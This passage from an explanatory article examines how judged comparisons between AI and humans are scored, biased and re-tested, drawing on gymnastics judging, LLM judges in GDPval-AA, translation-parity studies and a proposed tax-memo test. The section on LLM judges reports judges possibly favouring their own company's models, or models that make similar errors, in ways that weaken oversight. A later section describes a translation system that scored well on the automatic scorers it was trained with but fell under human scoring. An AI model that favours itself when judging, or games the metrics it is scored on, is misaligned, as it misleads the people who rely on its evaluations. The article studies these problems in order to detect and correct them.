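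Trimming probably does restrain biased judges, particularly in men's finals, but one sport with one rule change can't show by how much.

### When exaggeration doesn't pay

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that a judge can do no better than mark honestly under the median rule if her preferences are "single-peaked". Preferences are single-peaked when a judge has an ideal final mark and is less happy the further the result is from it.

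Suppose one of five judges thinks a run deserves 90, and the other four give it 84, 85, 87 and 88. If she gives 90, the median is 87. Giving 100 leaves the median at 87, and giving 80 lowers it to 85, further from the 90 she wants. With the mean, giving 90 produces 86.8 and giving 100 produces 88.8, so exaggerating brings the result closer to 90.

A judge who wants her compatriot to get the highest possible result has a reason to exaggerate, even when the result is the median. If she thinks the run deserves 86 but gives it 100, the median rises from 86 to 87. The median limits the damage, because she can't push the result past the next judge's mark. But if three of the five judges make a deal, they can choose any result they like.

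Krumer and colleagues describe two laboratory experiments on rules for combining people's reports. In one, from 2021, more people reported honestly under the median than under the mean. In the other, from 2023, people misreported under every rule, but by less when the rule trimmed more. In both experiments, people divided a budget between projects about which they truly disagreed, which is quite different from marking the same performance by the same code.

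In 2007 the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment, a voting method based on the median. Judges grade each candidate in words they all understand in roughly the same way, such as Excellent, Very good, Good, Acceptable and Poor. The candidate with the best median grade wins. When the number of grades is even, the median is the lower of the two middle grades. If two candidates tie, you remove one median grade from each and compare their medians again.

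Suppose memo A gets Excellent, Very good, Good, Good and Poor, and memo B gets Very good, Good, Good, Acceptable and Acceptable. Both have a median of Good. After you remove one Good from each, the lower of the two middle grades is Good for memo A and Acceptable for memo B, so memo A wins.

Majority judgment can contradict a pairwise comparison by the same judges. Here the median grades are Good for memo C and Acceptable for memo D, so memo C wins, even though two of the three judges think that memo D is better:

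| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo C | Poor | Good | Very good | Good |
| Memo D | Acceptable | Poor | Excellent | Acceptable |

An AI could have a win rate of 67% when judges' preferences are counted but come second when their grades are combined, without any judge changing her mind. Supporters of using grades would say that they contain information missing from a bare preference, while critics would say that the result shouldn't go against what most judges prefer.

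### Adjusting for strict and erratic judges

The methods so far treat every judge alike. But if a strict judge marks most of the AI's memos and a lenient one marks most of the lawyers', the lawyers will have an unfair lead. Many-facet Rasch measurement, which the statistician John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s, estimates each judge's severity at the same time as the quality of each piece of work. For two neighbouring marks, *k* − 1 and *k*,

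log(P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)) = quality − task difficulty − judge's severity − step *k*

where step *k* is how hard it is to earn mark *k* instead of the one below. Suppose that quality minus task difficulty is 1.2 and the step is zero. A strict judge with a severity of 0.5 then gives the higher of the two marks 67% of the time, and a lenient one with a severity of −0.5 gives it 85% of the time. The model works backwards from the marks to find the values that fit best.

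The model can separate the judges' strictness from the quality of the work only if judges mark some of the same work, or if a chain of shared work connects them. If one group of judges marks all the AI's memos and another marks all the lawyers', a low score could come from strict judges or weak memos, and the model can't separate the two.

The model also measures each judge's consistency as the ratio of how far their marks stray from its predictions to how far they should stray by chance. A ratio near 1 is normal, and a ratio of 2 suggests an erratic judge. An adjustment can correct for a judge who is always three points too strict, but not for one who is three points too strict on Monday and three points too generous on Tuesday.

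Heiniger and Mercier designed their marking score, which the international gymnastics federation uses to evaluate its judges, to catch both problems. If *e* is again the gap between a judge's mark and the panel's median, and σ is the usual error for a routine of that standard, then

marking score = √(average of (*e*/σ)²)

A typical judge has a marking score of about 1. Squaring the errors makes large mistakes count heavily. A judge whose scaled errors on three routines are 1, 1 and 1 has a score of 1.0, while one with errors of 0, 1 and 2 gets 1.29, although their average error is the same. A judge who is always too generous also gets a poor score, because the federation wants its code applied correctly and doesn't plan to adjust the marks later.

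The federation can use the scores to send its best judges to the most important competitions and to decide which marks deserve a second look. The system flags a mark if its distance from the median is more than twice the usual error multiplied by the judge's own marking score. Precise judges have lower marking scores and so get less leeway, which makes it hard for a judge with a good record to cheat unnoticed. If the usual error is 0.15, the system flags a precise judge with a score of 0.6 for a mark 0.2 from the median, but doesn't flag an erratic judge with a score of 1.5 for a mark 0.4 away.

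Heiniger and Mercier also tried scoring judges on whether they put gymnasts in the right order, and advised against it. Some versions penalized good judges for a small slip between two medallists and rewarded erratic ones who happened to get the podium right. Simple agreement rates in AI evaluations have a similar weakness, because they treat picking the slightly worse of two memos the same as picking a terrible memo over an excellent one.

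Like the marking score, the Rasch model can't detect a bias that all the judges share, because it measures each judge's severity relative to the others. If all but one of the judges overrate confident writing, the one who doesn't will look too strict under the Rasch model and inaccurate under the marking score.

### When the odd mark out is the right one

Suppose four lawyers give a memo 8 out of 10, and a fifth gives it 3 because she knows a higher court has overturned its main precedent. The mean is 7, but the trimmed mean and median are both 8. Using either of these to protect the panel from a dishonest judge would also discard the score of the only judge who noticed the problem.

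No formula can distinguish the two cases using only the marks, but somebody can ask the judge for her reasons. According to Heiniger and Mercier, the gymnastics federation systematically reviews the video after a competition when judges' marks for a routine differ widely. The equivalent for memos would be to look up the precedent.

Judges can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose litigators prefer a memo that argues hard for the client, and lawyers who negotiate contracts prefer one that sets out the risks on both sides. If four litigators give the first memo a 9 and four negotiators give it a 5, the average is 7, a score none of them gave. A memo that all eight score 7 has the same average, but a client preparing for trial should choose the first memo.

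Pooling groups of judges with opposing preferences is especially misleading in win rates. If 80% of expert readers prefer a human's story and 80% of ordinary readers prefer the AI's, a panel with equal numbers of each gives the AI a 50% win rate, which looks like parity. A panel with three experts for every ordinary reader gives it 35%. The result depends mostly on whom the testers recruited. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem in their fiction study by reporting experts' and ordinary readers' preferences separately.

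The mental-health experts who rated AI responses disagreed for a similar reason. Hiring thirty experts instead of three would make the average rating more stable, but that average would combine several schools of thought in proportions set by whoever hired the experts.

### Language models on the panel

A language model can judge hundreds of memos in the time a lawyer needs for one, so evaluators may want to add models to the panel or replace the people entirely. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts about 66% of the time. If the experts are correct about 82% of the time and the grader's mistakes are independent of theirs, the grader is correct about three quarters of the time.

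Patwardhan and colleagues left 12 of the 220 public tasks out of the automated grading, partly because the grader had no internet access and could run only one programming language. The grader also handled sounds other than speech poorly, which is a problem when the task is to produce music.

The grader, itself an OpenAI model, fell further short of the experts when scoring OpenAI's models than when scoring other companies' models. This could mean that it favors work in its own style, but doesn't prove it.

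GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' ranking based on the same tasks, uses only LLM judges. The first version relied on a single one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In version 2.1, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains, the ranking works like this:

1. Each model attempts the 220 public tasks, with tools for running code and searching the web.
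2. The system picks two models' files for the same task and labels them A and B at random. After an initial round, it favours pairs of models with similar ratings, because those comparisons are the most informative.
3. One judge, chosen from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, reads the task and both sets of files and picks the better one or declares a tie. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini.
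4. A statistical model turns the results into Elo ratings.

Only one of the three judges votes on each comparison, so the other two can't outvote it when it makes a mistake. Rotating the judges still dilutes any one judge's preferences. If one judge chose its own company's models 6 percentage points too often and the other two were neutral, the average effect would be about 2 points.

Crowd-BT, the statistical model in the last step, estimates how reliable the judges are from past judgments and corrects for random mistakes in much the same way as the win-rate formula for imperfect judges. It doesn't correct for a taste that all three judges share, because a judge who follows that taste looks reliable.

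A comparison with people was added and later dropped. Version 2, on which OpenAI reported GPT-5.6's rating, set human performance at 1,000 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and GPT-5.5 had 1,531. Under the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.5 would beat a professional about 95.5% of the time, with ties counting as half a win. OpenAI's own figure for the same model was lower, at 84.9%, even though OpenAI counted ties as full wins.

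LLM judges may rate AI work higher than OpenAI's judges did, but the models also worked with different tools, and most of a rating comes from comparisons with other AI models. The announcement doesn't say how Artificial Analysis measured human performance. Version 2.1 replaces the human reference point with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose rating is fixed at 1,600.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so the order of these models is uncertain. Neither Meta nor Kimi's maker has a model among the judges, which is some evidence that judges' bias toward their own company's models doesn't decide the ranking. The margins account for chance in which comparisons were run, but they would be just as narrow if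 all three judges shared a bias.

Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test built with the company Harvey, in which GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 each check every item on a marking sheet. Artificial Analysis checked whether the judges favoured models from their own families and found minimal bias. Asking whether a memo mentions a particular clause probably allows less favouritism than asking which of two whole memos is better.

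Shared errors are the larger worry. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that LLM judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. A judge could therefore favour a rival company's model without recognising its style.

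Those models are now old, but Haverals and Martin's experiment with labelled stories found a different shared bias. The AI judges' preference for passages labelled as human-written was more than twice as strong as people's, and averaging all 13 judges would not have removed it.

An LLM judge can still improve a human panel if its errors differ from people's. For example, the mean of three human judges with *s*² = 1 and *r* = 0.3 has an error variance of 0.53. Suppose the LLM judges are as accurate as the people, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and only 0.1 with the people's.

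| Panel | Error variance |
|---|---|
| 3 people | 0.53 |
| 6 people | 0.42 |
| 3 people and 1 LLM judge | 0.40 |
| 3 people and 3 LLM judges | 0.40 |

Adding one LLM judge to a panel of three people helps slightly more than adding three more people, because the LLM makes different mistakes than people do. A second and third LLM judge add no further benefit, because they mostly repeat the first one's mistakes, and they can inflate the scores of AI work. If LLM judges score AI work 4 points too high, one of them on a panel of four raises the AI's average by 1 point, and three on a panel of six raise it by 2.

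## What happened when judged claims were tested in other ways?

Finding a mistake that a whole panel of judges shares requires testing the claim in another way, with different judges, more context or a result that the judges don't control. Researchers have done this most thoroughly in machine translation. One famous claim that a machine had matched human translators was in doubt within five months, but by 2025 stricter tests supported similar claims for other systems in many languages.

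### Microsoft's parity claim

In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between the scores that people give to a machine's translations and to human ones.

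The judges were bilingual crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. They saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning, from 0 to 100. Microsoft's system averaged 69.0 and the human translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 scores for each.

The researchers were careful. They included deliberately bad translations to catch inattentive workers, repeated the test on other sentences and released their data. They also limited their claim to one kind of text and one pair of languages.

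But a test can fail to find a significant difference either because there is none or because the scores are too noisy to reveal one. The score of 69.0 combines three rounds of scoring on one set of sentences. Hassan and colleagues also ran one round on each of three other sets. The human translation beat the same system on all three, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points, though none of these gaps was significant by itself.

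### Whole articles instead of single sentences

In August 2018, two teams re-tested the claim using the translations Microsoft had released. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, recruited professional translators with nearly 14 years' experience on average. The translators compared human and machine translations of single sentences and whole articles, and could call a tie. Four of them checked both versions against the Chinese for accuracy. Another four read only the English and chose the version that was better written.

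| Votes, leaving out ties | For the human | For the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

The professionals had no significant preference when judging the accuracy of single sentences, much like Microsoft's crowd workers, but they significantly preferred the human translation when judging whole articles. One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A judge who sees only one of those sentences cannot notice that the name changes. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so a test on single sentences could not reveal one of its main weaknesses.

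The results depended on what the judges were asked, as well as on how much context they saw. Even when the translators saw one sentence at a time, they judged the human translation to be better English, but Microsoft had asked its workers only about meaning.

The study was small, and the translators often disagreed. The 178 votes on the accuracy of whole articles came from four translators reading the same articles, so they are weaker evidence than 178 independent votes would be. Läubli and colleagues also left out some votes on single sentences because the translators who cast them had already read those sentences in the full articles.

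### Half of the Chinese had started as English

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the "Chinese" sentences in Microsoft's test came from English news translated into Chinese for an earlier contest. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so these sentences would be easier for the machine to translate.

The researchers asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank Microsoft's translation, the human translation and Google Translate's. The judges could see the sentences before and after the one they were ranking. They ranked the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's on texts first written in Chinese. On texts first written in English, they ranked Microsoft's slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

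Toral and colleagues then reanalyzed the crowd workers' original scores using only the texts first written in Chinese, and the human translation scored significantly higher. Microsoft's own judges, scoring one sentence at a time, had therefore preferred the human translation on the texts that best represent translating Chinese news. This preference was not visible in the overall results because they also included the other half of the test.

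Läubli and colleagues used only articles written in Chinese and found no significant difference in accuracy for single sentences, which seems to conflict with this result. But their comparison had fewer than 200 votes, while Microsoft had thousands of scores, so they could easily have missed a small human lead.

The judges' expertise probably mattered too. On texts written in Chinese, the two professionals rated the human translation 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's on the study's scale. The three non-professionals rated it only 0.38 points higher, which was not a significant difference, and they agreed with one another less. Toral and colleagues acknowledge how few judges they had, and with so few it is hard to separate expertise from personal taste.

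They also found grammatical errors and mistranslations in the human translations of texts originally written in English. They suspected that an inexperienced translator had written these translations or had lightly corrected a machine's output. Microsoft's system may have matched the human translations of those texts partly because the human translations were poor.

### The same scale with different judges

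The 2018 studies changed several things at once, so the 2020 edition of WMT, the annual translation contest, provided a clearer test of the judges' role. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations from 0 to 6, with the rest of the document in view. A second group of professionals marked every error instead. A major error usually counted for five points and a minor error for one, so lower scores were better. For example, a passage with one major error, such as a mistranslated phrase, and two minor ones, such as awkward phrases, scored 7.

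The table shows where one human translation from Chinese to English finished, along with VolcTrans, the machine that had won the contest.

| | Contest's crowd workers | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 9th of 9 | 7th of 10 | 2nd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |
| VolcTrans | 1st of 9 | 5th of 10 | 3rd of 10 | 3rd of 10 |

The judges in the two middle columns used the same scale and saw the same context, so the human translation's rise from seventh to second must come mostly from the change of judges. The professionals also scored each passage three times instead of once, which reduces chance errors. Both groups of professionals scored another human translation highest.

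Marking errors didn't change these two rankings, but it made the gap easier to see. The human translation averaged 3.62 error points per passage, and VolcTrans averaged 5.03.

Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to check. For an earlier project, linguists had paraphrased a German translation as freely as they could. The contest's judges, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked the paraphrase last of ten, but the professionals who marked errors ranked it third, ahead of every machine.

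In English to German, the machine translations had about four times as many error points for mistranslated words and phrases as the human translations. Professional translators could have their own shared bias, such as a preference for the way their colleagues write, but that would not easily explain this difference.

*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-tested claims from the 2019 contest and rejected all except the claim that machines translated from English to German as well as people did. A year later, the professionals in the study by Freitag and colleagues ranked all three human translations from English to German above every machine translation. This casts some doubt on that claim, although the texts, machines and translators had changed.

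### Machines ahead under stricter rules

By 2025, the contest had adopted most of the changes the critics wanted. Annotators marked errors in the context of whole documents and then, for most languages, scored each passage from 0 to 100 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). Every text was originally in the language the machines had to translate from, and the organisers chose many of the texts for their difficulty.

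The contest had human translations for 15 language pairs. They finished in first place, alone or tied, in only six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, matched or beat the human translation in ten. The gaps varied widely:

| From English to | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
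| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

Some of this variation comes from the human baseline. Different agencies translated into different languages, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that the translations may not have been checked as thoroughly as a published novel or a sworn legal translation. The Russian translation may have been poor. The annotators also differed, and included professional translators, company staff, students and paid online crowd workers.

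The Serbian result held when a translation researcher scored 40 documents again, in nine versions. The researcher had noticed that the official annotators missed obvious errors, marked some correct passages as wrong and penalised some systems heavily for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. In the new scoring, two other systems' scores fell noticeably, and the human translation seemed better than its official score. Gemini still had a higher overall score and fewer errors than the human translation.

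The researcher also marked passages that read as naturally as original Serbian while keeping the full meaning. These made up about 4.2% of the human translation and 3.5% of Gemini's. One machine that had ranked in the middle had the highest share, 5.7%, though it also made many grammatical mistakes. This was one person's opinion of a small sample, but it suggests that counting errors misses something readers value.

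Human scoring also changed the ranking of Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system. It came first on a combination of automatic measures for every language pair but one, but finished considerably lower when human annotators scored it. Its developers had trained it with automatic scorers similar to those used in the first ranking, which Kocmi and colleagues suggest may explain the drop.

The comparison with people may soon be harder to repeat. In its plans for the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to produce the human versions by editing machine output, and expected many language pairs to have no human version. If a machine beats an edited machine translation, the result doesn't show how a translator working alone would have done.

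### Research ideas before and after the work

One way to test a research proposal is to carry out the research. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a 2024 paper by Chenglei Si and colleagues, compared proposals by 49 specialists in language technology with proposals on the same topics by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seventy-nine specialists reviewed the proposals without knowing which were the AI's. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI's proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible, but that gap could have been due to chance.

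In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas, assigned at random, and wrote a short paper. Twenty-four of the ideas came from the AI and 19 from people. New reviewers then scored the papers blind.

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure the study compared: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

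It makes sense that effectiveness scores would change once reviewers could see whether a method worked. The fall in novelty scores is more surprising, since carrying out an idea doesn't change how original it is. Reviewers may recognise a familiar method more easily once somebody has spelled out every step, or a disappointing result may lower all their scores.

The study had 43 projects, so a few unlucky assignments could have moved the averages. It is much stronger evidence that the AI's lead shrank than that the human ideas were better. The ideas came from a single field, and the AI model is now very old. The second set of scores also came from reviewers, who had more information than the first panel but could still be wrong about which projects will matter in five years.

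The first reviewers did find the AI's proposals more novel, but their scores did not predict well how good the finished research would look.

### Would a client accept the work?

A natural test of AI on paid work is whether the client would accept what it delivers. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, comes close to that test. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, video production and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. Human evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

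In the first results, the best system, an agent called Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 passed 1.7%. A month earlier, GPT-5 had won or tied at least 39% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval, the test by Patwardhan and colleagues.

The two tests differed most in the kind of work they involved. GDPval consists largely of shorter jobs that produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, while a freelance project might call for a 3D model or an edited video, which the AI systems of 2025 were much worse at producing and checking. A better model can't explain the gap, because GPT-5 was tested on both.

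Longer projects also have more parts that can go wrong. Suppose a model gets each part of a job right 70% of the time, and the client needs every part to be right. The model would succeed on 70% of one-part jobs but only about 2.8% (0.7¹⁰) of ten-part jobs. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can look competitive on short tasks and nearly useless on long ones, even when both tests are accurate.

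The Remote Labor Index still depends on judges, who have to imagine whether a client would accept the work. A real client might ask for a revision, or accept a rougher version at a tenth of the price. High agreement between the judges would be weak evidence that they judge well, because two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

Those first scores are more than a year old, and AI agents have improved greatly since, so the 2.5% doesn't show what a client could get from an agent in December 2026. The difference between GPT-5's two results is still a good reason not to read a GDPval score as the share of paid work a model can do.

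### Do GDPval gains predict use?

How much businesses use a model may indicate something about its value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes a December 2026 report in which Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar of OpenAI compared GDPval scores with use. Their sample was people on ChatGPT's two business plans. Between late April and late November, the average active user's weekly requests to OpenAI's frontier models grew 3.5-fold, while requests to all models grew 1.4-fold.

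The frontier models' share of use tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34.

A correlation of 0.34 means the two measures share about 12% of their variation (0.34 squared). With only 19 departments, this estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be strong or absent.

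Even a strong correlation would not have shown that GDPval's judges were right. If the judges overrate attractive slides and marketing departments like them too, a model that makes prettier slides would gain both on GDPval and in use, even if the content got no better. Use can also grow because a company changes its default model or employees have read about a new release. And the figures compare AI models only with one another, not with the people in those departments.

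A weak correlation is equally poor evidence against GDPval. A department's work doesn't match GDPval's tasks exactly, and errors in measuring either improvement or use would make a real link look weaker. Engineers who already relied heavily on the older models might have had little room to increase their share of frontier use, however much GPT-5.6 improved. According to Newsroom America, the report concludes that benchmarks may help forecast use but don't capture everything that influences it.

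### What changed each verdict

| Case | First result | What changed | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese news, 2018 | Machine level with the human | Context, judges and choice of texts | Human ahead |
| Chinese news, 2020 | Human behind the machines | Judges | Human ahead |
| Serbian, 2025 | Gemini ahead of the human | A second annotator | Gemini still ahead |
| Research ideas | AI's proposals more novel | Somebody carried them out | AI's lead gone |
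| GPT-5's paid work, 2025 | At least 39% wins or ties | Kind of work and standard for passing | 1.7% accepted |

In most cases where the AI lost its lead, the later judges had information that the first ones lacked. Depending on the case, they could read the rest of the article, had a professional's command of both languages, or could see how the experiment turned out. Google's medical system AMIE, which lost its large lead over doctors when it moved from actors to real patients, fits this pattern less well because the doctors gained information too. In the Serbian case, the second annotator worked from the same documents as the first, and the main result stayed the same.

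Researchers tend to re-test claims that are famous or that they already doubt. They don't re-test the hundreds of unremarkable comparisons that would probably give the same result again, so the failures in this table don't show that most judged claims fail.

Like the claims, the re-tests go out of date. Läubli and Toral and their colleagues had good evidence that Microsoft's 2018 system was worse than a human translator. Someone who relied on that evidence in 2025 to choose a translation agency over Gemini would have chosen correctly for Icelandic but, going by the contest's results, wrongly for Serbian.

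## How should a judged comparison between AI and people be run?

An accounting firm wants to know whether an AI system could write the firm's tax memos to clients. A typical memo answers one question, such as whether a client who moved from California to Texas in June owes California tax on a bonus received in August. The AI's developer says it writes better memos than accountants do. A proper test would go roughly as follows.

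### State the claim before anyone writes a memo

"AI beats tax accountants" is too vague to test. A better claim is that experienced tax accountants will prefer the AI's memos to those of certified accountants who have at least five years' experience of small-business and personal tax and who get four hours, their usual research database and no AI. A firm whose accountants already use AI at work may care more about whether the AI alone beats an accountant using it. Testing that claim requires memos that accountants wrote with the AI's help.

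The testers should decide in advance how to count ties and which result would count against the AI. Otherwise they can look at the scores and then choose whichever comparison the AI did well on. The tasks should be a random sample of the questions clients asked in the past year, because a developer who picks the tasks can pick easy ones.

Many published tests are weak on these basics. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. While 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers usually can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

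Only 13.0% of the benchmarks used any human ratings, so these figures mostly describe tests that a program scored. The percentages are also only approximate, because when a second reviewer went through 46 of the papers, agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Give each question to two accountants

The testers give each question to the AI and to two accountants drawn at random from the same pool, neither of whom wrote the question. Judges compare the first accountant's memo with the AI's, and also with the second accountant's.

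Leaving out ties, the second accountant should win about half the time. If she wins only 40%, and there are too many comparisons for that to be luck, something in the procedure favours the first accountant. If, for example, the office manager gave the first slot to the best people, the AI faced unusually strong opponents and its win rate is too low. The control also shows how often two competent professionals tie, which the firm needs to know before it can interpret the AI's ties.

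Wei and colleagues provide a checklist of the other details about the human baseline that testers should report.

### Use one format and separate the scores

An editor who doesn't know who wrote each memo puts them all into the firm's template without changing the advice. The testers keep the originals so that presentation can be scored separately.

Before anyone answers the questions, three senior accountants rate how hard each one is. If they rated the questions after reading the memos, a memo full of obscure treaty provisions might make an easy question seem hard. With these ratings, the testers can report whether the AI's lead comes mainly from easy questions.

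The main judges read the memos in the firm's template, mark every major and minor error, and say which memo they would rather send. Small-business owners, who are probably better judges of clarity than accountants, then read the original versions and answer questions about the advice in them. If the AI wins on clarity and loses on correctness, the firm could let it write drafts and have accountants check them. The firm would miss this option if it had only a single overall score.

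### Train the judges and keep them apart

The international gymnastics federation's current *General Judges' Rules* (FIG, 2026) require judges to pass a new exam for every four-year Olympic cycle. The exam is entirely practical. A computer marks it, and the officials who review the results see each judge's number instead of a name. A judge's exam results and experience determine which of four categories they are placed in. At the Olympics, only judges in the top two categories may mark execution, and only those in the top category may judge difficulty.

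For the tax memos, a half-day exam would be enough. Candidates read memos in which the testers know all the errors, and those who miss too many don't become judges. The rest discuss what they missed, so that everyone means the same thing by a "major error". Judges who learn a mistaken standard together will all apply it, so it would help to have people from outside the firm write the exam.

To prevent conflicts of interest, the federation also doesn't let judges mark close relatives or let presidents of national federations judge at all. Execution judges generally can't watch from the competition floor while gymnasts train there before the event, presumably so that they don't form expectations. The firm should likewise exclude judges who work for the AI's developer, and it shouldn't show any judge the AI's earlier memos.

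Each judge then works alone and sees the pairs in a different random order, with the order of the memos within each pair also randomized. In aerobic gymnastics, FIG's *Functions and Criteria of the Juries* forbids judges to consult previous scores, use a phone or talk to other judges while marking. The gymnastics judges also keep shorthand notes so that they can explain a mark later. Writing a sentence or two of reasons for each choice would let the memo judges do the same.

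### Plant errors and repeat some of the memos

The gymnastics federation can track a judge over thousands of marks, and Heiniger and Mercier consider this much more precise than an exam on 30 routines. A judge of tax memos might make only 30 comparisons, so the testers have to learn more from each one.

The federation's marking score also can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes. Testers can catch such mistakes by planting errors, because they know the right answer. Microsoft's researchers planted bad translations, but a tax expert should notice subtler mistakes. For example, California taxes people on pay for work they did in the state, even if they have left by the time they are paid. The testers could change a correct memo to say that the client owes California nothing on a bonus she earned there because she was living in Texas when it arrived.

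Say there are 20 judges, and each gets five memos with a planted error, mixed in with the ordinary ones. That makes 100 planted errors, half in the AI's memos and half in the accountants'. The judges catch 60% of the errors in the AI's memos and 80% of those in the accountants', perhaps because the AI writes more smoothly. They also find genuine errors, 30 in the AI's memos and 32 in the same number of accountants' memos. The testers can then estimate how many errors there really were:

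estimated errors = errors found / share of planted errors caught

That gives 50 errors for the AI (30 / 0.6) and 40 for the accountants (32 / 0.8). The AI probably made more errors, even though its raw count was slightly lower.

The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are about as easy to spot as genuine ones. If they are easier to spot, the AI and the people both made more errors than the formula gives. Nobody can plant a kind of error that no one knows about. The main results must also exclude the altered memos, since counting a planted mistake against its supposed author would be unfair.

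Five planted errors are too few to justify removing a judge. A judge who normally catches 70% of errors has a 16% chance of catching two or fewer out of five, so a rule that removed everyone below half would remove about one in six such judges. The gymnastics federation has a sensible safeguard against wrongly penalizing judges. When its software finds a judge significantly biased, expert scoring done after the competition must confirm the finding before the case goes to the sport's disciplinary body.

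Hidden repeats test whether judges agree with themselves. A couple of weeks later, each judge gets three earlier pairs again, with the memos in reverse order. Across 60 repeats, judges might choose the same memo both times in 46, whichever memo came second in 10, and whichever came first in 4. The 10 to 4 split may reflect an advantage for the memo read second, but it could easily be chance.

The more useful figure is how often judges agree with themselves, which is 46 times out of 60, or 77%. If they agree with one another 71% of the time, most of their disagreement comes from inconsistency, and clearer instructions or more time might help. If they instead agreed with themselves 95% of the time, they would hold stable but different opinions about what makes a good memo, and the testers should find out what divides them. Some judges will remember their first choice, which makes them look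 more consistent than they are.

### Check a sample against something other than opinion

For 40 of the tax questions with numerical answers, two specialists independently calculate the tax due, using tax software, and settle any differences. The testers then look at the pairs where only one memo has the right figure. If there are 25 such pairs and the judges preferred the correct memo in 20, their preferences are a fairly good guide to correctness. If they preferred it in only 13, a high win rate would be very weak evidence of good tax advice.

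The specialists shouldn't know which memos the judges liked, because that could sway them. Heiniger and Mercier warn of the same problem in gymnastics, where the federation's technical committees review the video and analyse the judges' work after every final. Reviewers who know the judges' names and marks may drift towards those marks.

Questions without a numerical answer are harder to score. For legal memos, the testers could use disputes that a court is about to decide and compare the memos with the ruling afterwards. Old cases are less suitable because the AI may have learned the outcome in training.

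### What gymnastics can now measure

Gymnastics has gone further and started to measure some of what judges used to estimate by eye. In a V-sit, a gymnast supports himself on his hands with his legs pointing straight up. According to FIG's *MAG NLT#01* (2025), a newsletter on men's gymnastics, he loses 0.1 points if his legs are up to 15° short of vertical and 0.3 if they are 15° to 30° short. Beyond 30° he gets no credit for the element, and a judge will struggle to see the difference between 29° and 31°.

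The federation has been developing a judging support system with the Japanese company Fujitsu since 2017. According to Life.ru's *Международная федерация гимнастики хочет заменить судей на ИИ* (2026), which draws on an interview in The Athletic, four to eight cameras film each apparatus, and software locates the gymnast's joints, builds a three-dimensional model and measures the angles between body parts.

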